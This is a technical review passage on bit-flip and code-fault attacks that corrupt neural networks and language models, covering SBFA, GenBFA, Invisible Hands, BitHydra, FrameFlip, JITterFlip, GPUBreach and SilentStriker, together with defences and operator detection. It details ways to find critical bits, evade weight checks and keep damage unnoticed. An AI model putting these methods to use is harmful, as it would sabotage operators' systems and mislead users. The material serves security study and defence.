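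Errors can also spread from one token to the next, because the model uses its own output as input. *SilentStriker* (2025) points out that a single corrupted weight can therefore cause a cascade of errors in an answer. An image classifier doesn't have this feedback, because it gives only one answer per picture.

### From three flips to one

*AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) reported the first striking evidence that large language models are less robust than expected. Flipping three bits in an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B Instruct reduced its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 67.3% to 0% and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text by a factor of 100,000. The model has about 64 billion bits, so the attack changed about one in 21 billion. Karamat and colleagues class it as software-based, meaning that the flips were simulated.

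Progressive bit search recomputes the gradients after every flip, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. Das and colleagues developed GenBFA to avoid this. It finds a sensitive layer, tries changing groups of weights in it, and then uses an evolutionary method that repeatedly recombines and alters the most damaging sets of flips to find a smaller set. But the older search works on language models too. Guo and colleagues ran it on a Llama 3 model of the same size, also in simulation, and needed three flips to reach 0%.

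Their own method, SBFA, usually needs only one. It gives each weight this score:

score = size of the gradient × largest change from one allowed flip

A flip is allowed only if the new weight stays between the smallest and largest weights in its layer. Suppose a layer's weights range from −1 to 1, and one of them is the 16-bit 0.5 from the earlier example. Flipping its top exponent bit is not allowed, because it would turn 0.5 into 32,768, far outside the range. The largest allowed change comes from flipping the sign bit, which turns 0.5 into −0.5, a change of 1. With a gradient of 0.3, the score is 0.3.

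The limit makes it harder for a check for extreme values to catch the altered weight. It also avoids crashes, since a weight near the format's maximum may lead to results that the program can't represent. In the test on Qwen-1.8B, progressive bit search without the limit stopped with a numerical error after four flips, when accuracy was still 73%.

The score doesn't show whether a flip would raise or lower the loss, so some high-scoring flips might help the model. SBFA therefore tests the 100 highest-scoring flips one by one and keeps the most damaging. It can avoid scoring most weights because no allowed flip can change a weight by more than the width of its layer's range. If a weight's gradient multiplied by that width is too small to reach the top 100, SBFA can also skip every weight in the layer with a smaller gradient. In Qwen3-14B, this cut the number of scores to compute from 14.8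 billion to 15,569, and the search took about 18 minutes on one A100 GPU.

Guo and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. These are the MMLU results with 16-bit weights, again in simulation:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the worst single flip | Single flips found that brought accuracy below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 0% | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 0% | 15 |
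| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 0% | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 0% | 38 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 68% | 0% | 52 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 72% | 0% | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 0% | 40 |

The last column is a minimum, since the search tried so few candidates. It shows no sign that larger models are safer.

Quantised versions held up slightly better. The standard software for 8-bit weights still keeps small groups of numbers, such as biases, in a 16-bit format. When the attack could also change those 16-bit numbers, one flip was enough in all 14 combinations of model and test. When it could change only the 8-bit integers, one flip was enough in 11. The other three took three, five and seven flips, and two of those three involved Gemma 3-12B. Abumandour and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in image networks.

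The attacker needs white-box access, and each result is the best of three runs. Someone with a copy of the model can repeat the search as often as they like, so the best run is a fair measure of what an attacker could do, but it overstates how reliably one search succeeds. Each accuracy comes from only 100 questions, which is enough to distinguish 0% from 70% but not to rank models that ended at 4% and 8%. Flips found with MMLU also reduced Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to 0% on SST-2 and on a set of maths problems, so the damage extended beyond the questions used in the search.

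### Why 0% is not guessing

Each MMLU question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses should score about 25%, as should one that always answers "A". The chance of guessing wrong on all 100 questions is 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion. The damaged model probably scored 0% because it no longer answered with a valid letter. Guo and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the right one, so a line break or a stray word counted as wrong.

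A later simulation supports this explanation. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, took 64 bits that GenBFA had picked in Llama-2-7B and flipped them one at a time. For 60 of them, at least 90% of the model's preferred answers were something other than A, B, C or D.

Even so, 63 of the 64 flips reduced the model's accuracy by less than half. The two findings are compatible only if the accuracy score compared the four answer letters with one another and ignored any other output. Llama-2-7B scored 47.1% before the flips, so falling to the chance level of 25% would be a loss of 47% of its original accuracy. If the score had required the output to match the correct answer exactly, the same damage would have reduced it to nearly zero.

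A score of 0% may therefore exaggerate how much a model has lost. The single flips that reduced Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to 0% on MMLU left them with scores of 32% and 41% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. The software that Guo and colleagues used for that test normally compares the probabilities a model gives to the options. Scores above the roughly 25% expected from guessing suggest that the models could still tell some right answers from wrong ones, although they could no longer state them. For anyone using such a model, it is about as useless as one that has lost both abilities.

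### Weights and activations of extreme size

One likely reason a single weight among billions can matter so much is that language models produce a few extremely large internal values, called massive activations or outlier activations, which magnify any error in the weights that multiply them. The critical weights that Liu and Chen found in OPT-125M all multiplied one such value.

Some weights are so important that setting just one of them to zero badly damages the whole model. Researchers call these super weights. A super weight may matter because it helps produce a massive activation that later layers rely on.

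The pattern of damage fits this explanation. Guo and colleagues found that harmful bits clustered in a few layers, and in Llama 3.1-8B many were in the feed-forward part of one early layer. When they excluded that part from the search, they still found 18 single-bit flips that each ruined the model.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) concludes that super weights depend on each model family's pattern of outlier activations. The paper reports setting the suspected super weights to zero in ten models. This seriously damaged the OLMo models but did not damage Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B. Size alone does not identify a super weight, since Qwen's largest weights, at 1.20, were bigger than OLMo-1B's, at 0.83.

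Qwen and Gemma may still be vulnerable. The test may have missed their critical weights, and a bit flip can enlarge a weight, which may do more harm than removing it. Guo and colleagues found single bit flips that ruined other Qwen and Gemma models.

### How much the attacker has to know

Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, use outlier activations to find vulnerable bits without computing gradients. They estimate that this halves the memory needed for an 8-billion-weight model, from about 68 to 34 gigabytes. Their search has three steps:

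1. The attacker runs a public model on public text and picks the layer that most changes the spread of the internal values.
2. Within that layer, the attacker multiplies the size of each weight by the overall size of the values it receives. A weight of 0.02 that receives 500 scores 10, while a weight of 0.5 that receives 2 scores only 1.
3. The attacker flips the top bit of each high-scoring weight in turn, measures the damage and keeps the flip that works best.

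The attacker then repeats the same flips in the victim's model. In simulation, no more than 16 flips were enough to wreck the text predictions of six models with 8-bit weights. Four models with 4-bit weights gave these results:

| Model | Flips | MMLU before | MMLU after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 39.5% | 23.5% | 13.8 | 665 |
| Llama-2-13B | 12 | 50.1% | 23.7% | 11.4 | 4,074 |
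| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 41.4% | 24.7% | 16.9 | 236,807 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | 56.9% | 22.9% | 13.8 | 139 |

MMLU fell to about 25% here rather than 0%, probably because the testing software compared the four answer options, so a model that guessed at random would still get about a quarter right. Perplexity shows the differences between the models much more clearly. DeepSeek-7B had almost completely lost the ability to predict text, while Mistral-7B was far less damaged despite taking the most bit flips.

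Almalky and colleagues say the attacker needs to know only the victim's architecture, but their search uses the weights of a public model with that architecture. If a company has adapted the public model, most weights will have changed only slightly, and the same positions may well remain critical. A model trained from scratch with the same architecture would have different weights, and there is little reason to expect the same positions to matter. The experiments mainly show that one set of bit flips damages a model on many tasks, which is easier than damaging a model whose weights the attacker has never seen.

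### Testing the chosen bits one at a time

Most attacks report the combined effect of several flips, or only the single worst flip. Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Aegis*, instead tested each chosen bit separately. They took five existing search methods, had each pick 64 bits in three language models, and restored the original weights after every flip. All flips were in 8-bit weights and simulated. The table gives the number of bits, out of 64, that cost the model at least a tenth of its MMLU accuracy:

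| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest early weights, model never run | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest early weights, refined by one run | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| Weight size × activation size | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Progressive bit search | 4 | 5 | 45 |
| GenBFA | 64 | 0 | 63 |

The first two methods come from Galil and colleagues, and the third from *Invisible Hands*. Across the whole table, 747 of the 960 flips did little harm, and GenBFA produced more than half of the other 213. A method that had ruined ResNet-50 with two flips did almost nothing to these language models when its flips were made one at a time. Its flips might do more harm together, since most of these methods were designed to build up damage over several flips.

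These results are consistent with the one-flip attacks, because an attacker with a copy of the model can test hundreds of candidate bits offline and needs only one that works. The third method found few harmful bits in Llama-2-7B, yet Almalky and colleagues ruined a 4-bit version of that model with one flip. The table does show, however, that not every bit with a high score will work.

Gemma-2-2B was harder to break than the other two models. GenBFA found no harmful bit in it, although progressive bit search found five. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in outlier activations partly explain this, but they did not test the idea. It would fit with the findings that removing large weights from Gemma-2-9B did no harm and that Gemma 3-12B resisted flips in its 8-bit integers. Any protection has limits, though, since one flip in a 16-bit number was enough to ruin Gemma 3-12B.

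Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are existing language models with an image-processing network attached. Their makers usually train the combined model further, which changes the weights. Wang and colleagues took nine such models, three built on each language model, and flipped the bits at the same positions without searching again. All 64 GenBFA bits from Llama-2-7B cut accuracy by at least half in each of its three descendants. In the Mistral descendants, 62 or 63 did. Only five or six of the bits that progressive bit search chose in Gemma-2-2B had that effect in its descendants.

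This is better evidence than *Invisible Hands* that an attacker can use a public model to prepare an attack that damages a private model derived from it. The evidence covers nine models and 300 questions. The attacker still has to know which public model the victim started from.

### Answers that never end

An attacker can also make a language model useless or expensive to run by stopping it from finishing its answers. A model ends an answer by generating a special end-of-text token. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) made this token less likely by flipping bits only in the weights that compute its score.

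The other tokens keep their scores, so their probabilities stay in the same proportion. Suppose the end token has a probability of 50%, "and" has 30% and "but" has 20%. If the end token's probability falls to almost zero, "and" rises to about 60% and "but" to about 40%, still a ratio of three to two. The text can therefore stay fairly fluent at first. In earlier attempts, Yan and colleagues flipped bits anywhere in a model, which often made it produce garbled symbols or fail numerically.

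In tests of ten models with between 1.5 and 16 billion weights, between one and four simulated bit flips made at least 90% of answers reach the limit of 2,048 tokens. In Llama 3 8B, one flip raised the average length from 260 tokens to the full 2,048, and the search for which bit to flip needed only four example prompts. The attacker must know the model's weights. In some cases, the overlong answers also revealed hidden instructions from the operator.

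*BitHydra* mainly raises costs by making the model's output longer. The output may still start with a correct answer, but the extra length keeps the operator's hardware busy and increases the bill for a customer who pays by the token. Many services limit answer length, which caps the cost of each answer.

Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, attacked mixture-of-experts models in a similar way. They are not the Lin and colleagues of the GPU attacks. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The team looked for experts that the router uses mostly when an answer is about to end:

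score = share of end tokens that use the expert − share of other tokens that use it

An expert used for 90% of end tokens and 5% of other tokens would score 0.85. The attack then flips three bits in the router for each targeted expert, so that the router stops picking that expert.

The results varied widely. In Mixtral, a model with 46.7 billion weights, attacking 37 experts made answers on a news-sorting test about 26 times as long, while accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 80%. The same attack lengthened answers on a reading test by just 48%. Such ratios look especially large for sorting tasks because a normal answer is only a few tokens long.

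The attack damaged DeepSeek-V2-Lite's general abilities as well as its ability to stop generating text. Eighteen bit flips aimed at six experts reduced its accuracy on SST-2 from 91.9% to 2%. A larger set of 120 flips pushed its perplexity above 5 million on two tests, so it no longer produced meaningful text. Lin and colleagues describe the attack as largely preserving the quality of answers, but it did not do so in this model.

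### No hardware test at frontier size

All these attacks on language models were simulated. Lin and colleagues state that they did not carry out the flips on a live system, and Wang and colleagues did not study the physical side. The closest to a hardware result is an older attack on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion weights. Karamat and colleagues list it as a hardware-based attack that uses Rowhammer to replace blocks of 128 weights with others, and report that it cut accuracy from 78% to below 5% in nine rounds.

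A single critical bit is of little use to an attacker if the memory cell that holds it can't flip. Guo and colleagues found dozens of alternative bits in some models, which improves the attacker's odds, but nobody has shown how often one of them would be stored in a weak cell in a real GPU. An attacker who already controls the GPU's memory doesn't face this problem.

Mixtral was the largest model in these bit-flip tests. Lin and colleagues also studied a coding model with 80 billion weights, but they switched its experts off directly instead of flipping bits. Mixture-of-experts models reached a trillion weights several years ago, and no result here covers a model that large. Companies don't publish the size of their strongest models.

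Large models also often run on many GPUs at once. Lin and colleagues argue that this need not stop an attack, though they did not test either of the two cases they describe. If each layer sits on one device, the attacker needs the same bit flips as before. If several devices hold copies of the same weights, the attacker would have to damage every copy, or the shared file data from which the devices load them. Size gave no visible protection between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, so it would be unwise to rely on size alone to protect larger models.

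## Can a model fail when its weights are intact?

A model can fail when its weights are intact because its output also depends on the code that multiplies them by the inputs. When Gaine and colleagues used a laser to make a microcontroller skip one instruction, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, although no weight had changed. On larger computers, a fault in code can do wider damage. Frameworks for building and running models, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, use a shared library (a file of ready-made routines) for matrix multiplication, so a fault in one routine can ruin every model that uses it.

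### How one bit reverses a decision

A computer stores instructions as bits, just as it stores weights. Some instructions are conditional branches, which send the processor to one of two places in the program depending on a test. On ordinary PC processors, the codes for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ in one bit, so flipping that bit reverses the decision. The reversed instruction is still valid, so the program often keeps running.

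The earlier neuron, with three inputs of 1 and weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, outputs 0.4. Its code might add up the products in a loop, where a branch sends the processor back for the next product if any remain. If a bit flip reverses the branch's condition, the loop stops after the first product and the output is 0.5. This fault would spoil every sum that goes through the loop, in any layer of any model, whereas a wrong weight affects only the calculations that use it.

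### One flip in a shared library

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this effect in FrameFlip, an attack described in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*. They targeted OpenBLAS, an open-source library that PyTorch, TensorFlow and other frameworks can use for CPU calculations. They first reversed the branches in its matrix-multiplication routine one at a time, rebuilding the library and measuring a model's accuracy after each change, and rejected changes that caused crashes or warnings. Then they used Rowhammer on a real PC with DDR4 memory to flip one chosen bit in the operating system's cached copy of the library.

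| Test | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | VGG-16 | 71.59% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| | ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| | ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | VGG-16 | 92.36% | 0.71% | 2.33% |
| | ResNet-34 | 95.14% | 0.71% | 2.33% |
| | ResNet-50 | 94.67% | 1.19% | 2.33% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | VGG-16 | 92.48% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
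| | ResNet-34 | 93.44% | 9.47% | 10.00% |
| | ResNet-50 | 93.58% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| Clothing, ten classes | LeNet | 88.91% | 6.53% | 10.00% |

The scores of exactly 10.00% suggest that the network gave every picture the same answer. Doing that on ImageNet would still have scored 0.1%, so it doesn't explain the 0% there. Li and colleagues explain that a reversed branch makes the same mistake every time, so an accurate network can become consistently wrong.

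The attacker doesn't need to know the model's architecture, weights or training data, because the harmful branches are largely the same across models. Li and colleagues compared 116 branches in simulation, and at least nine of them each made all ten models lose more than 88% of their accuracy. An attacker can thus use any convenient model to find a suitable branch. Retraining the victim's model doesn't help, because it doesn't change the library.

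The attacker has to know which library the victim uses, and the victim's program has to load the shared copy. This version of the attack would not affect a program with its own built-in copy of the routines. Li and colleagues tested only models running on CPUs under Linux.

Harmful branches are rare, much like harmful bits in 8-bit weights. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) simulated reversing each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a build of OpenBLAS, one at a time. Only 85 of the reversals, about one in 1,800, lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50, and another 148 made the program crash or stall.

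### Networks compiled into programs

Some developers use a compiler to turn a trained network into a stand-alone program. The compiler writes code for that network's particular layers, so the architecture becomes part of the program. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, examined 16 such programs, 15 of them image classifiers and one an image generator. They edited copies of each program, flipping one code bit at a time. For classifiers, they counted a bit as damaging if flipping it alone reduced the network to guessing without crashing the program.

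The programs had an average of 16,599 damaging bits each, about 2% of the code bits tested. That share is far higher than in OpenBLAS, probably because a general library contains many routines that a given network never uses. Quantisation gave little protection. The three quantised programs had a smaller share of damaging bits but more code, so each still had over 11,000.

Chen and colleagues studied 60 of the damaging bits by hand. Some flips reversed or disabled decisions, and others made a layer read or write its data in the wrong place. In one case, a flip shifted stored numbers by two bytes. The next read joined parts of neighbouring numbers, which could produce a value of around 100 million and overwhelm the rest of the calculation.

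Usually, about half of the bits that ruined one program also ruined programs with the same architecture but different weights. For a quantised GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the share was only about a sixth. To prepare an attack on a model whose weights they didn't know, the researchers trained ten networks of the same architecture on random noise with arbitrary labels, then looked for bits that ruined all ten. About 70% of those bits also ruined the target model, compared with 2% of bits chosen at random. The search took 41 hours on average, but an attacker could reuse the result against any model with the same architecture and compiler settings.

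The team then used Rowhammer to attack nine programs on a real computer with DDR4 memory, five times each. It took an average of 1.4 bit flips to reduce a program's accuracy to about 10%, which is no better than guessing, and none of the programs crashed. This average is consistent with a 70% success rate per flip, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.4. The accuracy of a quantised ResNet-50 fell from 86.9% to 9.6%. The attacker has to query the model after each flip to learn whether the flip worked.

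### One branch in NVIDIA's matrix library

GPUs use their own libraries, so FrameFlip doesn't apply to them directly. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues tested the same idea on cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. They had already taken control of the GPU's memory by corrupting its page table, so they didn't need to flip a bit in the code. They simply overwrote one branch with an instruction that does nothing. They did this on a real RTX A6000 with ECC off, using five ImageNet models:

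| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.68% | 0.12% | +1.26% |
| VGG-16 | 72.20% | 0.10% | −4.32% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.28% | 0.10% | −6.62% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.10% | −2.92% |
| Inception-V3 | 69.90% | 0.10% | −6.64% |

Lin and colleagues chose the branch using AlexNet alone, and the same change ruined the other four models. They accepted only branches that changed the running time by less than 10%, because an operator might notice a model that suddenly became much faster or slower.

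The library code had 5,436 branches, and 1,000 random attempts over 24 hours found none that harmed every model. The team then found the branch by disabling large parts of the code to see which mattered and individually testing the 25 branches that remained. This took less than two hours.

An attacker with this much control could overwrite the weights instead, but changing the library avoids having to locate and study each model's weights. It also evades any check that covers only weights.

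### A flip in main memory that ruins a model on the GPU

The weight attacks SBFA and GenBFA degraded recent language models only in simulation, but an attack on code has done so on real hardware. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked the part of PyTorch that prepares work for the GPU. Two of the team's researchers had also worked on FrameFlip. The targeted code runs on the CPU, chooses which prepared calculation to use, and sends it to the GPU, where the weights are. The experiment used four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, on a PC with DDR4 memory without ECC.

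A single Rowhammer flip in main memory made all four tested models produce gibberish, even though the weights and the GPU's own code stayed intact. Qwen3-8B's perplexity rose from 8.8 to 2,524, and that of a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model rose from 24 to 120 million.

A flip in a different branch left the answers exactly the same, so checking them alone would find nothing wrong. But the answers took about 100 times as long, because PyTorch stopped using its fast prepared calculations. Qwen3-8B took 106 seconds to answer a request that normally took 0.85 seconds.

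These branches did not transfer between models as reliably as those in FrameFlip. In simulation, Wang and colleagues found five branches that could garble a model's output, but only one of them affected all four models. They also found ten that slowed answers down, and five of those affected all four.

Resistant GPU memory, such as HBM, is not enough to protect a model, because the flip happens in the computer's main memory. But servers commonly have ECC in main memory, and the team did not carry out the attack on a machine with ECC or DDR5.

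### Why checks on weights miss the fault

Many defences against bit-flip attacks compare the weights in memory with a correct copy or make the model less sensitive to changes in them. Neither approach helps if the code is corrupted while the weights stay intact. Wang and colleagues tested two such defences on a smaller Qwen model, using software to inject the faults. LM-Fix, which detects and repairs flipped weights, caught all four weight flips but missed both code faults. FaR, which rewires a model so that individual weights matter less, made almost no difference. One code fault raised perplexity about 36,000-fold with or without FaR.

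A second model can also fail as a check if it uses the same library. DeepDyve compares each answer with that of a smaller network and repeats the calculation if they disagree. Under FrameFlip, both networks gave wrong answers, and DeepDyve had a false-alarm rate of 99.42%. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because DeepDyve could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. An operator who saw alarms on almost every answer would still know that something was wrong, but repeating the calculation with the damaged library could not fix it.

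Keeping the model secret also becomes less useful. Yao and colleagues needed the weights for DeepHammer, while the attack by Abumandour and colleagues and the one on compiled programs needed only the architecture. FrameFlip and JITterFlip need neither. The attacker must instead know the exact version of the software, because the positions of critical bits change when the code changes. Much of this software is public, so an attacker can study it on another computer beforehand.

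### Whether code is easier to protect

Code is arguably easier to verify than weights, partly because it is much smaller. In the compiled ResNet-50 programs that Chen and colleagues studied, the code took up between 81 and 216 kilobytes, while the network's 23.5 million weights would take up 94 megabytes at 32 bits each. A library also normally stays the same while it runs, and everyone with the same build can use the same checksum. Yan and colleagues found that the vulnerable functions in OpenBLAS came from only eight source files.

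The objection is right about how much work checking takes, but an operator still has to check the right code, and check the copy in memory. According to Wang and colleagues, PyTorch's CPU-side compiler software alone has 181 source files and about 139,000 lines. Lin and colleagues note that users cannot normally inspect the library code in a GPU's memory. The check is also code, so an attacker might flip the branch that decides whether to raise an alarm.

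Some existing code checks look for jumps to places where the program should never go, so they would miss a reversed branch, because both of its destinations are legitimate. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest duplicating important branches, checking their outcomes or verifying the code, and monitoring response times to catch the slowdown attack. Li and colleagues propose keeping the instructions that would do the most harm if altered in a secure enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects from other programs. They also suggest that compilers could arrange the code so that changing a decision takes several bit flips.

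Protecting only the branches in a compiled network would not be enough, because many other instructions are vulnerable. Chen and colleagues call for integrity checks designed for such programs, and Chen, Yuan and colleagues later developed one in *BitShield*.

Yan and colleagues instead try to hide the critical bits. Their method inserts do-nothing instructions at random places in the code, which shifts the rest so that an attacker no longer knows which bit to flip. Rebuilding OpenBLAS this way took less than a second, so they suggest doing it as often as every ten minutes. In their simulations of FrameFlip, the models kept their full accuracy. The protection works only if the attacker can't read the new version of the library, whereas FrameFlip relies on the attacker and the victim sharing the same copy.

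## Would the operator notice?

Checks on weights or code find only the damage they look for, so an operator may first learn of an attack from the way the model behaves. Researchers often call bit-flip attacks stealthy, but they use the word for three different things. An attack can leave no trace in files or logs, it can avoid crashes and numerical errors, or it can keep the answers looking normal. Few attacks do all three:

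| Fault | Files and logs | Errors while running | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 flips in VGG-16, on a real PC | Model's file unchanged | None | Nearly always the same class |
| Two flips in one block of GPU memory with ECC on, on a real card | Entry in the system log | The GPU stops | None until someone resets the GPU |
| One flip that slows PyTorch, on a real PC | Files on disk unchanged | None | The same as before, but about 100 times slower |
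| 50 flips chosen by *SilentStriker*, simulated | Model's file unchanged | None | Readable but mostly wrong |

The damaged VGG-16 passes a file check and runs without reporting an error, but anyone who tests it on ten labelled pictures will probably find the problem. An undamaged copy gets about nine right, while the damaged one gets about one. Many operators don't have labelled pictures at hand during normal use, though, so they see the model's answers without knowing whether they are correct.

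### Warning signs and their limits

**Invalid numbers.** When a result is too large for its number format, the computer stores it as infinity, and further arithmetic can turn that into NaN ("not a number"). Meta (2025) describes how one NaN can spread through a training run until the whole cluster stops. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, point out that flipping the top exponent bit of a bfloat16 weight can make it infinite. But the flip produces infinity or NaN directly only if the weight's size was at least 1 and less than 2. Most weights are smaller and become huge but valid numbers, so an invalid value appears only if a later calculation overflows. An 8-bit integer can't represent infinity. A check for extreme weights would also miss SBFA's flips, which keep the changed weights within the layer's usual range.

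Wang and colleagues simulated single bit flips in language models and counted how often a damaged model began its answers to different questions with the same string. Progressive bit search picked 64 bits in Mistral-7B, and flipping any one of 44 of them cut the model's accuracy by at least half. In at least 31 of those 44 cases, no single string began more than half the answers, so an alarm for repetition would have missed most of the serious damage.

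In Llama-2-7B, at least 14 of the 64 flips made one string dominate the output but reduced accuracy by less than a tenth. The string was usually "A", a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. Without any flips, the model got fewer than half of these questions right, so many of its wrong answers could probably change to "A" without reducing accuracy much.

A 100-fold slowdown is easy to notice, but the attack on NVIDIA's matrix library changed running times by less than 7%.

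**Memory-error counters.** When a GPU's ECC corrects a flipped bit, it increments a counter that even ordinary users can read. In the GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch for sudden rises, but they found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections and then mostly stops increasing. The card also replaces failing memory rows, which is another possible sign, but a triple flip that silently corrupts data doesn't trigger a replacement.

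The counter should still help against an attacker who is searching for weak cells. With ECC off, the team found about 14,300 flips per bank on the RTX A6000, so a similar search with ECC on would probably produce thousands of corrections before the counter failed. The counter would help less against an attacker who already knows which cells to flip and targets only those, and it can't help when ECC is off because no errors are corrected.

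An operator can regularly ask the model questions with known answers, but checking only whether the answers are right can miss faults that change the rest of the text. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports a simulation with OpenBioLLM, a medical language model with 8 billion weights. The researchers took 43 exam questions that the model normally answered correctly and flipped single bits in the running sums of one calculation. Flips in the top eight of the 32 bits changed the text in 84.9% of 86 trials but changed the chosen answer in only 5.8%, because the model gives its answer letter early, before the errors have built up.

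Comparing the whole text with a stored copy would therefore catch much more than checking only the letter. This works only if the healthy model always writes the same text for the same question, as OpenBioLLM did in this test. Many services add randomness to their answers, so they would have to switch it off for the check.

### Wrong answers that still read well

Most attacks on language models produce gibberish, which users notice at once. *SilentStriker* tries to avoid this. An ordinary attack looks for flips that raise the model's loss, but perplexity is the exponential of that loss, so the text becomes less natural as the attack succeeds. The *SilentStriker* team replaced the usual loss with a score that the attacker tries to lower:

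score = (summed probability of key words)² + perplexity

The key words are those that carry the content of the healthy model's answer. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, they include "Everest", "Nepal" and "Himalayas", but not "in" or "the". The attack suppresses these key words but not the small words that hold a sentence together.

Suppose an answer has six key words, each with a probability of 0.9, and a perplexity of 3. The probabilities sum to 5.4, and adding the square of that sum, about 29, to the perplexity gives a score of about 32. A set of flips that cuts each probability to 0.1 and raises perplexity to 8 lowers the score to about 8, so the search favours it. Another set that suppresses the words equally well but raises perplexity to 1,000 scores over 1,000, so the search rejects it.

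The search works like progressive bit search, except that each round keeps ten flips in one part of the network instead of a single flip. Five rounds give 50 flips, and two sample questions were enough to guide the search. The attacker needs white-box access, and all the flips were simulated.

These are the results for 8-bit models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Perplexity comes from Wikipedia text, and GPT-4o, another language model, rated fluency from 0 to 100:

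| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fluency before | Fluency after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 72.3% | 12.3% | 78.1 | 60.5 | 24.7 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 65.7% | 7.6% | 66.0 | 63.0 | 19.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 8.7% | 83.4 | 66.8 | 23.9 | 52.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% | 9.1% | 83.8 | 61.2 | 11.0 | 65.7 |

With the same number of bit flips, GenBFA reduced Llama 3.1-8B to 0% accuracy and zero fluency, and raised its perplexity to about 550,000. When *SilentStriker* left perplexity out of its own score, fluency fell to 8.5, which shows that including perplexity helps preserve fluency.

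The fluency ratings are much less convincing than they look, because the team told GPT-4o to be very lenient and to ignore facts, logic and coherence. The instructions allowed 60 to 80 points for text that might be meaningless, as long as a reader could recognise some words. All four damaged models and two of the healthy ones scored in that range.

The sample answers are a better guide. Asked for the tallest mountain, the damaged Llama 3.1-8B named Mauna Kea in Hawaii, which is defensible if height is measured from the sea floor. Asked for the boiling point of water, it replied that it was hoping for something like 0.7C or 1.2C. A user might take the mountain answer for an ordinary mistake, since undamaged models also invent facts, but the water answer would look odd to almost anyone.

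A casual reader may therefore not notice the *SilentStriker* attack for a while. An operator who runs even a short test would notice it, because a fall from 65.7% to 7.6% is far too large to be chance.

### Whether mild damage is harder to cause than collapse

An attacker who wants the damage to last for months would do better to cause only a small loss of accuracy. If a healthy model gets 70% of questions right, its score on 1,000 new questions will typically vary by about 1.4 percentage points by chance (√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.014). An operator could easily dismiss a loss of two points as noise.

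Published attacks rarely produce losses of that size. In *SilentStriker*'s test on the 8-bit Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy dropped sharply once the attack reached 20 flips and then changed little up to 60. With 4-bit weights, the sharp drop came at 40 flips. In the single-flip study by Wang and colleagues, most of the 960 flips did little harm, and 125 reduced a model's accuracy by at least half. Only 88 reduced it by between a tenth and a half. Of those, 63 were GenBFA flips in Llama-2-7B, and nearly all of the 63 pushed perplexity above 1,000.

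But these searches looked for the most damaging bits, so they can't show how hard it is to find moderately harmful ones. An attacker with a copy of the model can measure the harm from each flip in advance and choose one that does the desired amount. Flipping lower bits also changes a weight by less, so the attacker has a wide range of changes to choose from. *TFL* suggests that such fine control is possible. In it, Guo and colleagues used fewer than 50 flips to make language models give chosen false answers to chosen questions, with little damage to unrelated answers. The attack is targeted and its flips appear to have been simulated, but an attacker could adapt its search, which balances success against side effects.

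This kind of precision is harder on real hardware. Hammering often flips extra bits, which matters little if the aim is collapse but could spoil an attempt to cause a carefully measured drop in performance. The damage also has to last, and a restart or an update usually loads clean weights. An attacker can get around this by changing the file on disk, but then loses the advantage of leaving the file intact. Collapse is probably easier to cause in practice, but no experiment described so far has tried to produce a small, general drop in performance on real hardware.

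An attacker can also limit the damage to a few machines. If a service spreads its requests evenly over 500 servers and the model on one of them is badly degraded, only 0.2% of requests are affected. Users who reach that server may get nonsense, but the service's average quality barely changes.

### How long Anthropic's software bugs lasted

Three bugs at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how long such partial damage can last. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. They were mistakes in software and configuration, not attacks or hardware faults.

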